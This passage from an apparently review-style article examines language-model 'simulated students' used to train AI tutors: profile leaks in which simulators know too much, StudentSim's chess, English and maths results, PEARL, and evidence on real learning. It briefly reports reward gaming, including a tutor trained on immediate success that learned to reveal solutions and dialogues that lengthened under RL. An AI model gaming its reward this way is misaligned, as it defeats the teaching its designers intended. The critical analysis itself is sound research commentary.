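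The tutor would also learn little from training. If RL compares four hints for the same mistake and each has a 95% chance of success, all four succeed 81% of the time. When they do, no hint scores above the average, so there is no better hint to reinforce.

Do and colleagues trained much of this behavior away by fine-tuning two of the smaller models on replies in which the student corrected the mistake only after relevant feedback. On the school maths problems, this raised selectivity by 0.56 for Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) and 0.45 for Llama 3.1. On a set of real multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.25 and 0.09. RL with a reward proportional to the selectivity score usually added a little more. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the example replies to fit the researchers' definition of a good simulated student, so the gains in selectivity may not make the simulators more like real students.

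### Simulated children and human teachers

Simulated students taught by people also show knowledge they are supposed to lack. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, analysed 3,339 utterances by simulated children in 130 conversations with teachers and trainee teachers. Each child had a detailed profile. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so for 325 − 74 he gets 351 instead of 251. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325, the simulator gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's method produces.

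Human annotators had found 488 utterances that broke with the profile. The researchers included only conversations with at least one such break, so the count doesn't give an overall rate. The errors tended to make the simulated child too capable. In the subtraction conversations, 67% of the breaks showed knowledge or methods that the child shouldn't have had, and 12% showed unwarranted awareness of a mistake or learning that the profile ruled out. For a fifth-grade science task the figures were 55% and 11%, and for first-grade addition 37% and 8%. The opposite error also occurred, as when Raphael said "I don't know" to a subtraction problem that his profile implied he should attempt and get wrong.

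The researchers then replayed the teachers' questions that had led to leaks. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the children in the subtraction and science tasks, broke the subtraction profile again 62% of the time when given the question alone and 90% when also given the earlier conversation. On the science task, the rates were 22% and 47%. Some of that difference is expected because the researchers had picked the cases from conversations in which this model failed. Still, a developer who tests a simulated student with isolated questions could easily miss the problem.

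In the study by Xu and colleagues, more capable models generally kept to their student profiles better, but in the experiment by Do and colleagues they were worse at holding on to a misconception. The difference is probably due to the instructions. Xu and colleagues' profiles spelled out the misconception and told the simulator not to learn the correct method, and stronger models are better at following such rules. Without those rules, a stronger model's skill at maths would make it more likely to drop the misconception. But a simulated student that never learns is no use for training a tutor, which needs students who learn from good teaching and not from bad.

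### StudentSim

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, tried to get both properties by training on students' records. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on many students' records, then trained a separate copy for each of 60 students (30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students). For chess, the first stage used 100,000 examples from 100 players and the second used 1,000 from each individual. The simulators did worse when the researchers replaced the first stage with repeated training on one player's own examples, so other players' records helped.

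Fidelity measures how well a simulator reproduces a student's own answers. In chess, it is the share of new positions in which the simulator chooses the move the player made. Responsiveness is the share of the player's mistakes that the simulator corrects to a chess engine's best move after reading a tutor's guidance. The English and maths measures are similar, except that fidelity in English compares the rates and types of error in essays.

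| Subject | Simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Chess | GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Chess | Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| English | StudentSim | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| English | GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Maths | StudentSim | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Maths | GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Maia2 predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating, and it can't take guidance as input. StudentSim's chess prompt included five likely moves predicted by Maia2, while GPT-5.4's prompt did not, so the fidelity gap between StudentSim and GPT-5.4 is partly due to the extra information. StudentSim's six-point lead over Maia2 is a better measure of what the training added.

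StudentSim's fidelity score for maths was lower than a model would have got by ignoring the student and always picking the correct answer. The simulator had to pick which of four answers the student had given, and the students had been right on 70.6% of the problems, so this strategy would have scored 0.71.

Responsiveness has a more basic limitation, because it measures whether the simulated student reaches the correct answer after guidance, not whether it does what the real student did. The chess records come from ordinary online games, whose players received no tutoring. Language models with access to the best move wrote the guidance afterwards. In every example used to train the simulator, the student then played that move, so none showed a player misunderstanding the advice, rejecting it or improving only a little. StudentSim played the right move 99.6% of the time when the guidance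 explained the mistake and gave the correction, and still did so 76% of the time when the guidance consisted only of leading questions.

Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a tutor needs to know whether its guidance moved the student towards the intended answer, and that recording real students' reactions to each kind of guidance would be expensive. But a reward is useful only if it separates guidance that would work on a person from guidance that wouldn't, and a very obedient simulated student does this badly. The measure also includes no irrelevant guidance, so it can't show whether StudentSim would resist such guidance. At least in chess, the model doesn't seem to have been finding the best moves unaided, since a version trained without any examples of guidance reached them only 17% of the time.

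### A chess tutor and its raters

The researchers used the simulator from the first stage, which represents players in general, to train a chess tutor with 8 billion parameters. The tutor saw a position and a real player's mistake and wrote guidance, and the simulated player then chose a new move. The main part of the reward was

tanh(improvement / 500),

where the improvement is in hundredths of a pawn, as judged by the engine, and capped at 1,500 in either direction. A move that is better by one pawn earns 0.20, and one that is better by five pawns earns 0.76. Two checks, each a number between 0 and 1, then multiplied this score. One was lower if the guidance didn't use the preferred teaching style, which was asking questions, and the other was lower if it misdescribed the board. Guidance that won five pawns but had only an even chance of counting as the right style would earn 0.28 instead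 of 0.76.

Eight competitive chess players then rated guidance from this tutor, from the same tutor before RL, and from one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They gave 74 sets of ratings without knowing which tutor had written each piece of guidance.

| Tutor | No seriously misleading error | Teaching quality (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
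| Trained with GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim came first on all three measures, but the experiment doesn't show that a better simulated student was the reason, because the reward based on GPT-5.4 lacked the two checks. One check penalised errors about the board, which could explain why accuracy rose. The other rewarded asking questions, which could have raised the personalisation score, since raters judged personalisation for a student who likes to learn through questions. Teaching quality, which neither check targeted as directly, improved much less. Among the three strongest players, it rose only from 3.03 before RL to 3.17.

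Yang and colleagues count the checks as a benefit of StudentSim because the checks use the simulator's internal activations, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But they trained the style check using a simple classifier based on word counts, and the board check using a rule-based program and GPT-5.4's own labels. They could have used those same tools to score the other tutor. A fair comparison would give both tutors the same checks and change only the simulated student.

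The raters also judged the tutors' guidance themselves. The experiment did not test whether that guidance helped chess players learn, which the researchers leave to a later study.

### PEARL

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths tutor with a more elaborate simulated student. For each problem, the simulator lists the knowledge needed and tracks which parts the student has mastered. It also gives the student traits such as attention and perseverance, and decides what the student will do before writing the student's reply. A separate judge model scores the whole dialogue on eight qualities, including accuracy, not giving the answer away and emotional support.

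RL raised the judge's average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but the dialogues grew from 7 rounds to 17. The researchers added a penalty for extra rounds and improved how they combined the scores, which brought the dialogues back to 7 rounds and raised the score to 92.9. An independent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the trained tutor higher than the original Qwen3 model, 84.2 to 69.1. The largest gains were in encouraging students to reflect on their own thinking and in not giving away answers.

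The researchers also tested the tutor with two other simulated students. It beat the original model by 11.0 and 14.9 points with those, compared with 13.3 with its own. The robust evaluation matrix calls for this kind of test, and the result is somewhat reassuring. However, the scores for its own simulator are identical to those from the training judge, so the test seems to have used the same judge for the new students.

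Experts tried to tell simulated replies from real students' replies in the same tutoring conversations, and were right 61.8% of the time (guessing would give 50%). This tests whether a simulated reply sounds like a student's, not whether a simulated student would learn from the same teaching as a real one. Teachers also compared complete dialogues. They preferred PEARL to the original model 66.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL. The students in these dialogues were simulated, so a student who caught on too easily could have made a tutor look better to the teachers as well.

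### Evidence of learning

Few studies of AI tutors measure whether people learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Seventy-seven evaluated teaching quality and 14 used simulated students. Ten measured learning by real people, and only one tested whether that learning lasted or carried over to new material. The reviewers caution that many of the other studies never claimed to show learning. Their counts don't show how many tutors had been tested only on simulated students.

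The review describes an experiment in which training a tutor to raise the simulated student's immediate success rate made it reveal more solutions, while stricter rules about teaching lowered the success rate. Real students would also usually answer correctly just after reading the solution, so making the simulated student more realistic wouldn't fix this. The reward would have to depend on whether the student can later solve a problem without help.

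Adak and colleagues cite several controlled studies in which real students learned from AI tutors, usually with carefully structured help. The most relevant is a five-month high school trial that combined a language-model tutor with RL that chose the difficulty of practice problems. Students whose problems adapted to them did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. The reviewers describe the system as adapting to signals from students' interactions, and they don't mention a simulated student. The trial therefore supports using RL to choose what students practise, but it isn't evidence that training on simulated students works.

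Neither PEARL nor the chess tutor has had a test of this kind. Doroudi and colleagues discovered through such a test that the gain their student model had predicted for the 2017 fractions policy did not occur.
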